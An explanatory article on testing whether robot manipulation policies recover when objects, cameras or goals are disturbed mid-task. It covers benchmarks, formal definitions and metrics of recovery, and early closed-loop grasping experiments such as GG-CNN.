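# Perturbing objects and scenes mid-task to test recovery in robot policies

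## What is a mid-task perturbation test, and what does it test?

A mid-task perturbation test checks whether a robot responds to its surroundings as they are at that moment. The tester lets the robot begin a task and then changes something. In a simple version, a person slides a cup a hand's width to the left while a robot arm is reaching for it. The arm may move toward the new position and pick up the cup, or it may continue to the old position and close its gripper on nothing.

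If nobody had touched the cup, both robots would have picked it up, and the tester could not have told them apart. The robots differ in their *policy*, the program (usually a neural network) that maps what a robot observes to its next actions. Researchers call it *recovery* when the policy still reaches the original goal after a disturbance that would make continuing the earlier motion fail.

### The control loop

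A policy runs in a loop. Cameras and joint sensors supply an observation, the policy computes the next action, and the motors carry it out. In *RoboPRO*, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) write the policy as π(a_t | o_≤t, ℓ), the probability of choosing action a at time t, given all the observations o up to that time and an instruction ℓ such as "put the cup on the shelf". Many recent policies predict a short sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*, from each observation and carry out several of them before taking in a new observation.

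Control is *closed loop* when the robot acts on fresh observations throughout the motion, and *open loop* when it carries out a motion fixed in advance. Most learned policies are closed loop in structure, since they receive new images while the arm moves, but they don't necessarily use those images to correct the motion. If training has left the network's output almost independent of where a cup appears in the image, the arm will move much as it would without a camera. Testers move the cup during the task because the policy's design doesn't reveal whether it has this problem.

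### How the policies are made

In *imitation learning*, people steer the robot through a task, often only a few dozen times, while a computer records each observation and the action that went with it. Training then adjusts a network until it reproduces the recorded actions from the observations.

A *diffusion policy* also learns from demonstrations, but it starts each motion from a random sequence of actions and gradually removes the noise to produce a usable motion. This helps when people perform a task in several distinct ways and averaging them would produce a motion nobody demonstrated. Wang (2026) notes in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, citing earlier work by He and colleagues, that diffusion policies trained on small datasets largely reproduce their training sequences.

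A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) starts from a network that has already learned to connect images with text. Further training, mostly on robot demonstrations, teaches it to turn images and an instruction into actions. Some VLAs output actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words, while others generate continuous motion using diffusion or a related method called flow matching.

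In *reinforcement learning*, the robot, often a simulated one, tries the task many times and receives a numerical reward for success. Training makes the policy more likely to repeat the rewarded actions.

These labels overlap. The VLA π0, for example, learned from demonstrations and generates its actions by flow matching. Several groups have also used reinforcement learning to train VLAs further.

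### What testers change

Testers can interfere with the object, the robot, the cameras or the goal, and each kind of interference tests a different ability of the policy.

| What the tester does | What the policy has to do |
|---|---|
| Moves the target object, or the place where it should go | Locate it again and redirect a motion already under way |
| Blocks the grasp, forces the gripper open or takes the object away | Register that the gripper is empty and return to grasping |
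| Covers or shifts a camera, or adds noise to its images | Continue with poorer images, other sensors or memory |
| Knocks the arm | Continue from an unplanned arm position |
| Puts an obstacle in the way | Find another path to the same goal |
| Undoes a finished step | Work out which subgoals (the intermediate states that a task must reach and keep) still hold |
| Changes the instruction | Drop the old goal and take up the new one |

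The last row differs from the others because the goal changes. This perturbation tests whether the policy can switch tasks rather than recover in the strict sense.

Tests on real robots tend to be simple and use everyday objects. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) describes four. In the first, the tester moves some tape while the arm is reaching for it. In the second, the tester removes a container just as the gripper touches it, and the robot has to pick up a different one. In the third, the robot's instruction is to put a doll on an empty plate, or in an empty bowl if there is no empty plate. Someone drops an item onto the plate during the placement, so the robot must apply the condition again. In the fourth, the tester moves a bowl after the robot has already let go of the doll.

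Other testers interfere with the robot itself or undo its progress. In the real-robot trials in *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), testers shift the gripper as well as the target object. In *PRTS* (2026), people take away an item that the robot has grasped, or return a nearly completed task to an earlier state. *ARSTAG* (2026) shows an operator moving a brick or a screw and the robot grasping it again, but these are selected recordings, so they show that the robot can recover but not how often it does.

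*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,000 simulated cases covering eight kinds of change, including a moved target, a shifted camera and a sudden obstacle. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026), also in simulation, includes the same eight and adds a push on the arm, a block that slips from the gripper, and a revised instruction.

A failed trial does not by itself show which ability the policy lacked. To pick up a moved cup, a policy must register the move, steer to the new position and complete a grasp from an awkward angle, and a fault at any of these stages produces the same failed trial. Pakdamansavoji found that after the target block moved, the arm turned toward the new position within a few steps in both failed and successful runs. It passed through the block's old position in only 27 of 150 failed runs. The analysis was exploratory and covered ten policies in one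 simulator, but it is a reason not to read every failure as blind replay, since in most of these runs the arm responded to the move and the attempt went wrong later.

### Changing the scene before the robot starts

Most robustness tests change the scene, the camera or the wording of the instruction before starting the policy. This is *initial-state variation*, and people easily confuse it with a mid-task perturbation because the changes look so similar.

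The best-known examples build on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as its training tasks. Only the starting positions differ, and by so little that a person can barely see it. A policy that had stored a single path for each task, roughly the average of the demonstrations, would still pass, because the path would end close enough to the target for the gripper to close around it. If the target started on the other side of the table, the same path would miss it.

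Zhou and colleagues moved the objects to new regions and tested three VLAs that mostly succeed in over 90% of standard trials. The average success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero in all four groups of tasks. A newer model, π0.5, averaged between 8% and 38% depending on the group. In the group where it averaged 38%, π0.5 succeeded in at least 88% of trials on four of the ten tasks and in none on the other six. A comparison of trajectories also showed nearly identical motion when the experimenters removed the target, replaced it with an unrelated object, or turned the instruction into nonsense.

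*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested more models on more kinds of variation: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Changes to camera viewpoint and starting pose lowered success rates the most. π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a changed camera and to 6.6% with a changed starting pose. With a changed layout it scored 70.4%, which seems to conflict with the zero in LIBERO-PRO. Part of the explanation is that the layout category combines adding distracting objects, which hardly affected π0, with moving the target, which lowered its success rate much more. The size of the move also matters. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA and π0 collapsed when the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 kept working up to 0.4.

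Is this memorisation? To a large extent it seems to be, though the policies are not running blind. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success dropped to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the external camera and left the one on the robot's wrist, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. One plausible reading is that the images determine which learned motion the arm runs and how far along it is, with much less influence on where the motion ends. (Black frames are also unlike anything in the training data, and could upset a network for that reason alone.)

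Newer policies perform better from altered starts. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the policy ABot-M0 scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. Varied training data also helps, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues trained one model further on over 20,000 successful runs from altered scenes, and its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras but reached only 30.3% with changed starting poses.

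None of these scores measures how well a policy handles changes during execution. A policy that takes one photograph at the start, plans an excellent motion for that layout, and carries it out with the camera off could do very well on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, since nothing in those tests moves unless the robot moves it. The same policy would miss the cup whenever someone slid it away mid-reach.

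Zhang and colleagues found cases of this gap. They ran three policies on 1,000 cases each under three conditions, with the camera in its normal place, with the camera shifted from the start, and with the same shift made mid-task. In 84 of the 3,000 policy-case combinations, the policy succeeded in the first two conditions and failed in the third. In all 84, the policy received a new observation after the shift, so it had the information it needed, from a camera position where it could do the task.

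The reverse is more common, though. All three policies had a higher overall success rate when the camera moved mid-task than when it was out of place from the start. One of them, X-VLA, succeeded 12.4% of the time with a mid-task shift, 1.3% with a shift from the start, and 68.2% with no shift. The arm may already have covered most of the distance under good conditions by the time the camera moves.

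Pakdamansavoji separated these influences by running every case three times: with no change (Base), with the change in place when the instruction begins (Pre), and with the change arriving while the robot is moving (Mid). The loss of success then splits exactly:

Mid − Base = (Pre − Base) + (Mid − Pre)

The first bracket is the effect of working in a changed world, and the second is the effect of meeting the change mid-motion. Averaged over ten policies and eight kinds of change, the total was −6.9 percentage points, with −9.3 from the changed world and +2.4 from the timing. The benefit came from changes to what the robot sees, such as image noise, which lowered performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-motion. For changes to the position of things or to the robot itself, timing had no detectable effect (−0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to +0.9). A plausible reason is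 that progress toward a cup is still useful after the image turns grainy, but much less useful after the cup has moved.

### Why small errors grow

Policies struggle with both altered starts and sudden changes because of *distribution shift*, where the robot meets situations that differ from those in its training data. Imitation learning is especially vulnerable because skilled demonstrators rarely fumble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from a mistake.

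A policy can also cause the shift through its own errors. If the gripper drifts a centimetre too far to the right, it reaches a state that is rare in the demonstrations. The next action is then less reliable and may push the arm into states the demonstrations do not cover at all, a process called *compounding error*. Suppose a task has T steps and a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar states. If it always returns to familiar states after a mistake, it will make about εT mistakes on average. If its first mistake instead leaves it in unfamiliar states where every later action is also wrong, the expected number is roughly εT²/2. With 100 steps and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, that is about 5 mistakes per attempt instead of 0.1. Real policies fall somewhere between these two extremes, depending on how well they recover.

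Wang's experiments illustrate the mismatch between training and use. The policy looks up recorded moments that resemble the present one, blends the actions that followed them, and passes the blend to a small network for correction. During training, the lookup could find the same demonstration that the network was learning to reproduce, and the blend would then be almost perfect, which never happens in use. Hiding that demonstration during training exposed the network to the kind of flawed input it would later receive, and raised success on a cube-handover task from 60.5% to 83.5%.

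Knocking the arm puts the policy into an unusual state at a known moment, so the tester doesn't have to wait for it to drift into one. But a shove may not resemble the errors a policy makes on its own. A clumsy grasp that tips over a cup, for example, is a *policy-caused deviation*, the kind of disturbance that *RoboRecover* (2026) covers. A policy might recover when a tester nudges the cup but fail to recover after its own bad grasp.

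Some lasting damage does not come from compounding. In Pakdamansavoji's tests, the robot carries out up to five instructions in a row, and the eight main kinds of change stay in place to the end. In cases where the robot completed the affected instruction in all three runs, it went on to complete the next one 85.5% of the time with no change, 77.5% after a mid-motion change and 78.0% when the change was present from the start of the affected instruction. The last two figures are close, so the unfamiliar scene probably did most of the harm and the interruption itself did little.

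## What counts as recovery?

To count a trial as a recovery, a tester has to know that the robot reached its original goal after a disturbance, and that continuing the earlier motion would have failed. The first condition is usually easy to check. The second is harder to establish, and some trials that look like recoveries turn out not to be.

The original goal is whatever the instruction asked for, and sometimes more than one end state satisfies it. In the doll test from *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, the instruction accounted for the plate being occupied, so a robot that switches to an empty bowl still reaches the original goal.

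The goal also has to remain attainable, so *Back to the Familiar Future* keeps the target within reach. If a cup rolled off the table and out of reach, the failed trial would not be evidence about the policy.

### What can look like recovery

A policy can succeed by luck, since if a tester slides a cup two centimetres, an open gripper may still close around it on the old path. In *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints*, Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. In their system, a plan made of fixed skills controls the arm, while a separate detector locates the objects. They moved the target during simulated runs, first with all recovery mechanisms switched off and then with the system able to detect the object again and retry.

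| Distance moved | Successes without recovery mechanisms (of 150) | Successes with them (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 117 | 123 |
| 2 cm | 87 | 101 |
| 5 cm | 14 | 84 |
| 10 cm | 3 | 90 |

At 2 cm, 58% of the runs succeeded without any way to correct a miss, so a policy with that score might be unable to recover. At 10 cm, almost no runs succeeded by luck, so nearly all of the 90 successes must have come from recovery.

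Another check is to freeze the camera image. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark with 20 kinds of mid-task change, includes trials in which the policy keeps receiving the last image from before the disturbance. If the policy succeeds just as often with the frozen image as with live ones, its successes did not depend on seeing the change. When the target object moved, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of trials with live images and in none with frozen ones.

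The benchmark's summary measure compares this benefit with the benefit of live images in undisturbed trials:

G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen)

Here S₁ is the success rate with the disturbance and S₀ is the rate without it. For OpenVLA-OFT and the moved object, G was −46.1 percentage points, which implies that live images raised the success rate by about 51.5 points in undisturbed trials. A negative G therefore doesn't mean that the new images were useless. Equal scores with live and frozen images are good evidence of luck. A large gap is weaker evidence of recovery because a frozen image also ruins ordinary motion, as the undisturbed trials show.

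*Blind retrying* means repeating an action without regard to what the last attempt did. Trying again to grasp a cup this way works if the cup is still where it was, but fails if the first attempt knocked it over. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* imitated blind retrying by replaying actions from an undisturbed run after each disturbance. This lowered average success by 16.8 to 40.8 points across five policies compared with letting the policy continue, although it helped with some kinds of disturbance. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) calls repeated actions that make no progress "repetition loops" and reports them in more than 90% of each of four policies' failed trials on a low-cost real arm.

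Tracking a moving target is a different skill from recovery. A robot that follows a cup along a conveyor belt makes small corrections constantly and has to aim for where the cup will be when the gripper closes. In a typical recovery test, the cup moves once and then stops, so a slow policy can still look again and start a new reach. Grant and colleagues moved their objects over 40 simulator steps and then stopped them, and they make no claim about reliably grasping objects that keep moving.

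### Can a policy without memory recover?

Some policies choose each action from the current camera images and joint readings alone, with no record of what happened earlier. If a tester knocks a cup out of such a robot's gripper, the next image shows a cup on the table and an empty gripper, and the policy reaches for the cup much as it would at the start of any trial.

One view is that this policy merely acts and does not recover. In everyday use, recovering from a mistake includes noticing that something went wrong, and *RoboRecover* similarly describes recovery as inferring how task progress has changed and correcting it. Without a record of earlier steps, a policy may also repeat one it has finished. In an example from *HELM* (2026), a system that adds memory and failure checks to a VLA, the robot has to put a mug in a cabinet and then a bowl on a plate. OpenVLA placed the mug at step 12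 and tried to place it again at step 52, because step 12 lay outside its eight-step window. When HELM supplied a stored image from step 12, the policy went on to the bowl.

Training cannot fully remove this problem. Two equally common situations can look identical but require different actions, such as a closed drawer with a pen inside and a closed drawer without one. If a memoryless policy picks the right action for the first with probability p, it picks that same action with probability p in the second, where it is wrong. The policy is then right with probability at most 1 − p in the second situation, and at most half the time on average, unless it first does something that reveals the difference, like opening the drawer.

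The opposing view is that recovery should be judged by outcomes. If the image shows everything relevant to choosing an action, the right action is the same whether a cup fell where it is or someone put it there, so the policy doesn't need the history. Benchmark designers have largely taken this view. *RoboRecover* starts a policy's observation history at the disturbed state, so even a policy with memory has no record of the error. *EgoRecovery* (2026) starts trials after a failed attempt, for instance with a disk near its groove but not seated in it. The policy receives the robot's observations but no signal from a failure detector.

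Many failures have little to do with memory. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that missed a black bowl and carried its empty gripper to the plate anyway. A look at the gripper would have been enough to reveal the miss.

Liu and colleagues also report that recovery improved when policies received earlier images, but the comparison is hard to interpret because, according to their appendix, those policies had also trained on demonstrations of recovery. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, average recovery with earlier images was 1.4 points higher than without them for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.3 points lower for GR00T N1.5, another VLA.

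The outcome-based view is more useful for measurement because a tester can check whether the robot reached the goal, but can't easily check what a network has registered. The objection still matters when choosing a test, because a policy's lack of memory will show only if the current image leaves out something the robot needs.

### Two formal definitions

In *RoboRecover*, a task consists of a starting configuration, an instruction, a success criterion and a step limit. A deviation occurs when the robot's earlier actions or contacts disrupt normal progress and leave it in an abnormal intermediate state. That state is *recoverable* if the instruction and success criterion remain valid and other policies could still complete the task.

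The developers check the last condition by running four reference policies five times each from every candidate state and keeping only the states with 2 to 18 successes in 20 trials. This removes trivial cases, but also cases that a person could solve and current policies can't.

Liu and colleagues write their definition in symbols. Let G(s, l) equal 1 when state s satisfies the goal of instruction l. An action that takes the robot from state s_t to state s_f has caused a recoverable failure if

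- G(s_f, l) = 0, so the goal is not yet met;
- continuing the current execution from s_f does not lead to the goal;
- some sequence of recovery actions leads from s_f to a final state s_T with G(s_T, l) = 1.

The goal is unmet at almost every moment of an ordinary trial, so the definition relies mainly on the middle condition to separate failures from what Liu and colleagues call normal variations, such as a bowl that shifts slightly but remains in the gripper's path.

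The definition is also ambiguous. In the paper's notation, the policy itself continues. A closed-loop policy that would correct its own missed grasp does lead to the goal, so on a literal reading the miss was never a failure, and no policy could recover from its own failure. The surrounding text suggests a more sensible reading, in which the earlier sequence of actions continues unchanged.

Both definitions cover only changes that the robot itself causes. They exclude a tester sliding a cup by hand, but their other conditions apply to that case unchanged.

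### Kinds of failure

*RoboRecover* gives each disturbed state two labels. The *recovery stage* is the part of the task that the policy has to resume. In the examples here, the robot is putting a cup on a shelf.

| Recovery stage | What the policy has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Reach the correct object or region again | The gripper has drifted past the cup |
| Contact | Restore a grasp or other effective contact | The gripper is touching the rim without a firm hold |
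| Move | Resume carrying or moving the object | The robot is holding the cup but has stalled against the side of the shelf |
| Place | Bring the object to its target region | The cup is hanging over the wrong end of the shelf |

The *deviation type* describes what stands in the way.

| Deviation type | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong Target | The robot is interacting with the wrong object or region | The gripper is closing on a bowl |
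| Wrong Pose | The robot and object are badly positioned relative to each other | The gripper is too low to close around the cup |
| Stage Rollback | The robot has lost contact, its grasp or finished progress | The cup has slipped out on the way to the shelf |
| Scene Change | Earlier contact has altered the scene, so the old continuation no longer suits it | The arm has pushed a box in front of the cup |

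Only nine of the sixteen possible combinations occur in the test sets. Stage Rollback, for example, appears only with Approach, presumably because a robot that has dropped something usually has to reach for it again. Before settling disagreements by majority vote, the three annotators agreed on about 92% of stages and 83% of deviation types.

Liu and colleagues instead rank failures by how much the robot has to repair before it can continue.

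| Level | What the policy has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1, action retry | Repeat essentially the same action | A grasp misses and the bowl stays where it was |
| L2, action adaptation | Change the angle, direction or timing of the action | A moka pot has fallen over and needs a different grasp |
| L3, object state recovery | Restore the object first, then resume the task | A failed grasp has displaced a bowl, which the robot must put right before it can go on |
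| L4, environmental recovery | Clear or restore something else first | A bowl is blocking the way to a wine bottle |

A policy that retries blindly will pass at L1, where retrying is the correct response, but should fail from L2 upward. The boundaries between levels are not always sharp, because a fallen pot may need only a new grasp for one task but have to be set upright for another.

*Guava* (2026), which describes a compact robot agent trained partly on artificial mishaps, specifies what information each type of recovery needs. After a missed grasp, the agent must determine whether it secured the object. After a drop, it needs the object's new location. If the object moves after the gripper has lined up with it, the agent must judge whether the planned approach still works.

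### Measuring recovery

The *clean success rate* is the share of undisturbed trials, run from the normal starting state, that reach the goal. The *recovery success rate* (RSR) is the share of trials begun from disturbed states that reach the original goal:

RSR = (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Here N is the number of trials, and yᵢ is 1 if trial i succeeds and 0 if it fails. *RoboRecover* averages the trials for each state and then averages across states, which gives every state equal weight.

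Other work uses similar names for different quantities. In *HELM*, RSR is the share of episodes that the robot completes in full after a disturbance between two subgoals. The disturbance either shifts an object randomly by up to 5 cm along each axis or switches the gripper between open and closed. Some shifts are probably small enough that the robot's original motion still succeeds, and these successes also count toward RSR. Yu and Qiu count a recovery when the robot returns to a valid state and resumes progress, even if it later fails the task.

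Liu and colleagues add two measures. *Recovery degradation* (RD) is the proportion of a policy's performance that disappears after a failure:

RD = 1 − (M_post + ε) / (M_pre + ε)

M_pre and M_post are its performance before and after the failure, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because RD is relative, a fall from 80% to 40% gives the same value as a fall from 2% to 1%.

*Recovery consistency* (RC) measures how evenly a policy recovers across tasks:

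RC = 1 − Std(R_k)

R_k is the recovery success rate on task k, and Std is the standard deviation across tasks. The paper's main text describes RC as stability across failures within one task, but the formula measures variation across tasks.

Suppose two policies, A and B, each run 200 undisturbed trials. A makes a serious error in 50 of them and recovers from 30. B makes a serious error in 25 and recovers from 5. Each fails 20 times, so both have a clean success rate of 90%, even though A recovers from 60% of its errors and B from 20%.

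A tester runs both policies on three tasks and knocks the object out of the gripper every time. If performance before the disturbance was 90%, the results might look like this.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Recovery success rate on the three tasks | 90%, 60%, 30% | 25%, 20%, 15% |
| Overall recovery success rate | 60% | 20% |
| Recovery degradation | 0.33 | 0.78 |
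| Recovery consistency | 0.76 | 0.96 |

B has the better consistency score because it does badly everywhere. A policy that never recovered would score a perfect 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading RC together with RSR. Their results include Cosmos-Predict2-Policy, a world-action model (a policy built on a model that predicts how scenes change). It has a higher RC than the VLAs, for example, but recovers from L1 failures less often than OpenVLA-OFT in all four groups of tasks.

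### Disturbances by testers and errors by policies

A tester who causes the disturbance can control its timing, size and type. In the real-robot tests in *Imagining Recovery* (2026), the experimenters draw the impulse of each arm collision at random, record it, and replay it in the paired baseline run, so a gentler collision can't explain why one system succeeds more often. They also spread the disturbances over three points in the task, based on the undisturbed policy's shortest completion time.

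The tester decides what goes wrong, so a policy that scores well when the tester moves cups may still often tip cups over by itself.

Deviations caused by the policy itself show which errors it makes and what state it leaves behind, including damage that a tester might not think to create. Liu and colleagues found failures in which the objects had barely moved but the arm had ended up in an awkward position near the edge of its workspace. People steering the robot by hand sometimes had to straighten the arm before they could do anything else. But a strong policy makes few errors to study, and it is hard to isolate one cause when a bad grasp changes the object, the arm and the scene at once.

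In practice, tests mix the two sources. The LIBERO test set in *RoboRecover* has 200 disturbed states: 42 from ordinary policy runs, 127 from runs in which the developers added random noise to the robot's actions, and 31 that people steered the robot into. Liu and colleagues start from failures that policies produced without interference, but then shift movable objects by up to 2 cm and begin half the trials with the gripper open and half with it closed. In one example, a robot had picked up a bowl instead of the cream cheese. The recovery trial begins with the gripper open and the bowl beside the cheese, so the policy never has to let go of the wrong object.

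### Why a policy's own errors make a poor yardstick

Policies make different errors, so a recovery rate computed over each policy's own errors compares them on different problems. Yu and Qiu tested four policies in 80 trials each and divided each policy's successful recoveries by its opportunities to recover. The VLAs π0.5 and Wall-X each recovered eight times, but π0.5 had 26 opportunities and Wall-X had 39, so their rates were 30.8% and 20.5%.

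Part of the gap comes from how each policy's errors were spread across tasks. Neither policy recovered in a colour-sorting task, which accounted for 16 of Wall-X's opportunities to recover and 8 of π0.5's. If Wall-X kept its recovery rate on each task but had π0.5's mix of tasks, its overall rate would be about 25%. These counts are small, and errors within one task can also differ in how hard they are to recover from.

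A policy's recovery rate, the share of its errors that it corrects, can fall even when the policy improves. For example, a policy that corrects 30 of 40 easy errors and 1 of 10 hard errors has a recovery rate of 31 out of 50, or 62%. If better training cuts the easy errors to 4, of which the policy corrects 3, and it still corrects 1 of 10 hard errors, the rate drops to 4 out of 14, or 29%, even though uncorrected errors fall from 19 to 10.

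*EgoRecovery* and *RoboRecover* avoid this by starting every policy from the same disturbed states, but the choice of states can still favour some policies over others. When *RoboRecover*'s annotators select errors from ordinary policy runs, they discard any that the policy went on to correct. The policy that produced each remaining state has therefore already failed from it at least once, which lowers that policy's expected score compared with the others.

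## What did early grasping experiments with moving objects show?

Researchers first studied how robots respond when objects move in the simple task of picking something up. Most learned grasping systems of the mid-2010s worked open loop, which means they chose a grasp from a single image of the table and carried it out without using any new images.

Many robots grasped open-loop, choosing a grasp and then carrying it out without further visual feedback, mainly because computation was slow. Morrison, Corke and Leitner explain in *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (2018) that many programs generated a large number of possible grasps and scored them one at a time with a neural network. This took from about a second to tens of seconds, which is too slow to steer a moving arm. Open-loop grasping can still work very well if the object stays still, the arm moves exactly where it is sent, and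 positions in the image are precisely matched to positions of the arm.

### Visual servoing

*Visual servoing* relaxes these requirements by using a camera to steer the arm while it moves. The controller repeatedly measures the difference between the gripper's current and required positions, then moves the arm to reduce it. In position-based servoing, the controller first estimates where the target is in three-dimensional space. In image-based servoing, it works directly from the camera image, for example by moving the gripper until the target appears midway between the fingers.

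Researchers were testing robots on moving objects long before deep learning. *Automated Tracking and Grasping of a Moving Object* (Allen, Timcenko and colleagues, 1993) used two fixed cameras to guide an arm to a model train running around an oval track at 10 to 30 cm per second. Finding the train in the images took a quarter of a second. At top speed the train would travel 7.5 cm in that time, but the gripper had to be within a centimetre of it. The program therefore estimated the train's speed and the curvature of its path to predict where it would go next.

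Once tracking was stable, the program sent the gripper straight to the predicted meeting point without using vision, because new images would have arrived too late to help. Allen and colleagues describe the system as repeatable but give no success rate. The program had no advance knowledge of the track, but it relied on the train moving smoothly, so it couldn't predict a sideways shove from a tester.

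### Learning to steer toward a grasp

Older servoing programs usually needed either a model of the object or an engineer to specify which visual features to follow. Neural networks let robots steer toward objects they had never encountered.

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), between 6 and 14 robot arms attempted over 800,000 grasps in two months. A network learned from these attempts to predict g(I, v), the probability that a grasp succeeds if the gripper moves by v and then closes, given the camera image I. To choose a movement, the program samples 64 candidates, keeps the six with the highest predicted probability, fits a distribution to those six, and samples again from it, for three rounds in all. The arm starts the best movement, and the program repeats the calculation with a new image two to five times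 a second.

The robot uses the same predictions to decide when to close the gripper and when to lift the arm. It closes the gripper if closing immediately is at least 90% as likely to succeed as making the best movement first. If closing immediately is less than half as likely to succeed, the robot lifts the arm before moving sideways, so that it doesn't hit other objects.

In 100 attempts to pick objects from a bin, this method failed 20 times, while an open-loop version with the same network architecture and training data failed 43 times. Levine and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the open-loop version's inability to react when objects move, but they did not deliberately move objects in the counted trials. Feedback also compensates for worn grippers and inaccurate arm movements, so the 23-point difference doesn't measure how well the robot would respond if a tester moved the objects.

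Viereck, ten Pas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a visuomotor controller for real world robotic grasping*, counted trials with a deliberate disturbance. A depth camera on the robot's wrist recorded the distance to each visible point. A network trained on 500,000 simulated depth images predicted how far the hand would still be from the nearest good grasp after a given sideways shift and rotation. At each step, the program compared many small movements, picked the one with the shortest predicted remaining distance, and moved the hand halfway there while lowering it by 1 cm. Going only halfway limited the harm from a single bad prediction. These steps repeated about five times a second.

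The experimenters poured ten objects in a pile onto a sheet of paper, then disturbed the pile by shifting the paper once, by a random amount, after the controller's third step. They compared the controller with an open-loop method called grasp pose detection.

| Scene | Closed loop | Open loop |
|---|---|---|
| Single objects, not moved | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Pile, not moved | 88.9% | 94.8% |
| Pile, shifted during the attempt | 77.3% | 22.5% |

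Shifting the paper lowered the open-loop method's success rate by 72 percentage points and the closed-loop controller's by 12. The open-loop method had done slightly better in the undisturbed pile, so generally poor grasp choices can't explain its larger drop.

The open-loop robot could not react, yet 11 of its 49 attempts (22.5%) succeeded. Lucky grasps are more likely in a pile, because any object counts and fingers that miss one may close on its neighbour. The closed-loop controller also heads for whichever object is nearest the hand, so it may sometimes have lifted a different object from the one it was approaching before the shift. These grasps still count as successes because the goal was to pick up any object, but they don't show that the robot followed a particular one.

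### How GG-CNN works

Morrison and colleagues made the loop much faster with GG-CNN (Generative Grasping Convolutional Neural Network), which computes a possible grasp for every pixel of a depth image in one pass instead of scoring candidates separately.

1. The program crops the depth image, scales it to 300 by 300 pixels, and fills in missing values.
2. For each pixel, the network predicts the quality of a grasp centred there (from 0 to 1), the angle to which the gripper should turn, and the width to which it should open.
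3. The program smooths the map of quality values, so that an isolated high value counts for less, and finds the three highest peaks.
4. It picks the peak nearest to the grasp it chose in the previous cycle. Without this rule, the gripper might waver between two equally good grasps, such as the two ends of a screwdriver.
5. It converts the chosen grasp into a position and orientation in space and sets the gripper's velocity.

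A two-fingered gripper makes the same grasp after turning through 180°, so the network represents the grasp angle φ by predicting sin 2φ and cos 2φ, which are the same for both orientations. The program then recovers the angle from φ = ½ arctan(sin 2φ / cos 2φ).

The velocity in the last step follows a simple law:

v = λ(T_g − T_f)

T_g is the pose (position and orientation) of the chosen grasp, T_f is the pose of the gripper's fingers, and λ sets how fast the gripper moves for a given difference between them. If the object stays still, the gap shrinks exponentially. For example, if λ is 1 per second and a tester moves the object 100 mm to the side, the gripper starts moving toward it at 100 mm per second and slows as it gets closer, with 37 mm left after one second and 5 mm after three.

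When the object moves, T_g changes, and the gripper heads for the new position under this same law, which has no term for disturbances. Unlike the policies in LIBERO-PRO, GG-CNN cannot repeat a learned path after an object has moved, because it was trained only to find good grasps in an image.

Each cycle takes 19 milliseconds, including 6 for the network, which has about 62,000 parameters. Most earlier grasping networks had hundreds of thousands or millions. The camera delivers 30 images a second, so the controller receives new information about every 33 milliseconds.

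### The displacement test

Viereck and colleagues did not specify how far they shifted the paper. Morrison and colleagues set a minimum, which makes the test easier for other laboratories to repeat. After each attempt began, a person moved the object once by hand, shifting it at least 100 mm and rotating it at least 25°, measured against a grid on the table. The robot made ten attempts on each of twelve household objects and eight 3D-printed "adversarial" objects, whose curved and sloping surfaces are difficult to grip.

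| Objects | Not moved, open loop | Not moved, closed loop | Moved, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 67/80 (84%) | 65/80 (81%) | 66/80 (83%) |
| Household | 110/120 (92%) | 109/120 (91%) | 106/120 (88%) |

Across both sets, closed-loop control succeeded in 174 of 200 attempts with still objects and in 172 of 200 with moved ones. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 6. Moving the objects may have reduced success modestly, by too little for a test of this size to detect, but a large reduction is unlikely. An abstract of the journal version, *Learning robust, real-time, reactive robotic grasping*, reports 94% success for household items and the same 88% for household objects moved during the attempt.

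Morrison and colleagues did not test open-loop grasping on moved objects because they judged that the displacement would make success impossible. This is a reasonable assumption for single objects. They had limited the gripper's opening to about 70 mm, so most objects would have ended up well outside the fingers. In Grant and colleagues' simulated runs, grasps also rarely succeeded by chance after a 10 cm move. A few grasps might still have succeeded by chance, perhaps on the far end of a long object, but not enough to explain 172 successes.

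The assumption is weaker for piles, as Viereck and colleagues' 11 open-loop successes show. Morrison and colleagues repeated the pile experiment with similar objects and their own minimum displacement. GG-CNN succeeded in 76 of 94 attempts (81%), compared with 58 of 75 (77%) for the earlier controller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also used different robots, and the earlier shifts may have been larger or smaller. Eight of GG-CNN's 18 failures came from two runs in which the objects had settled into awkward arrangements, so the 94 attempts provide less evidence than 94 independent ones would.

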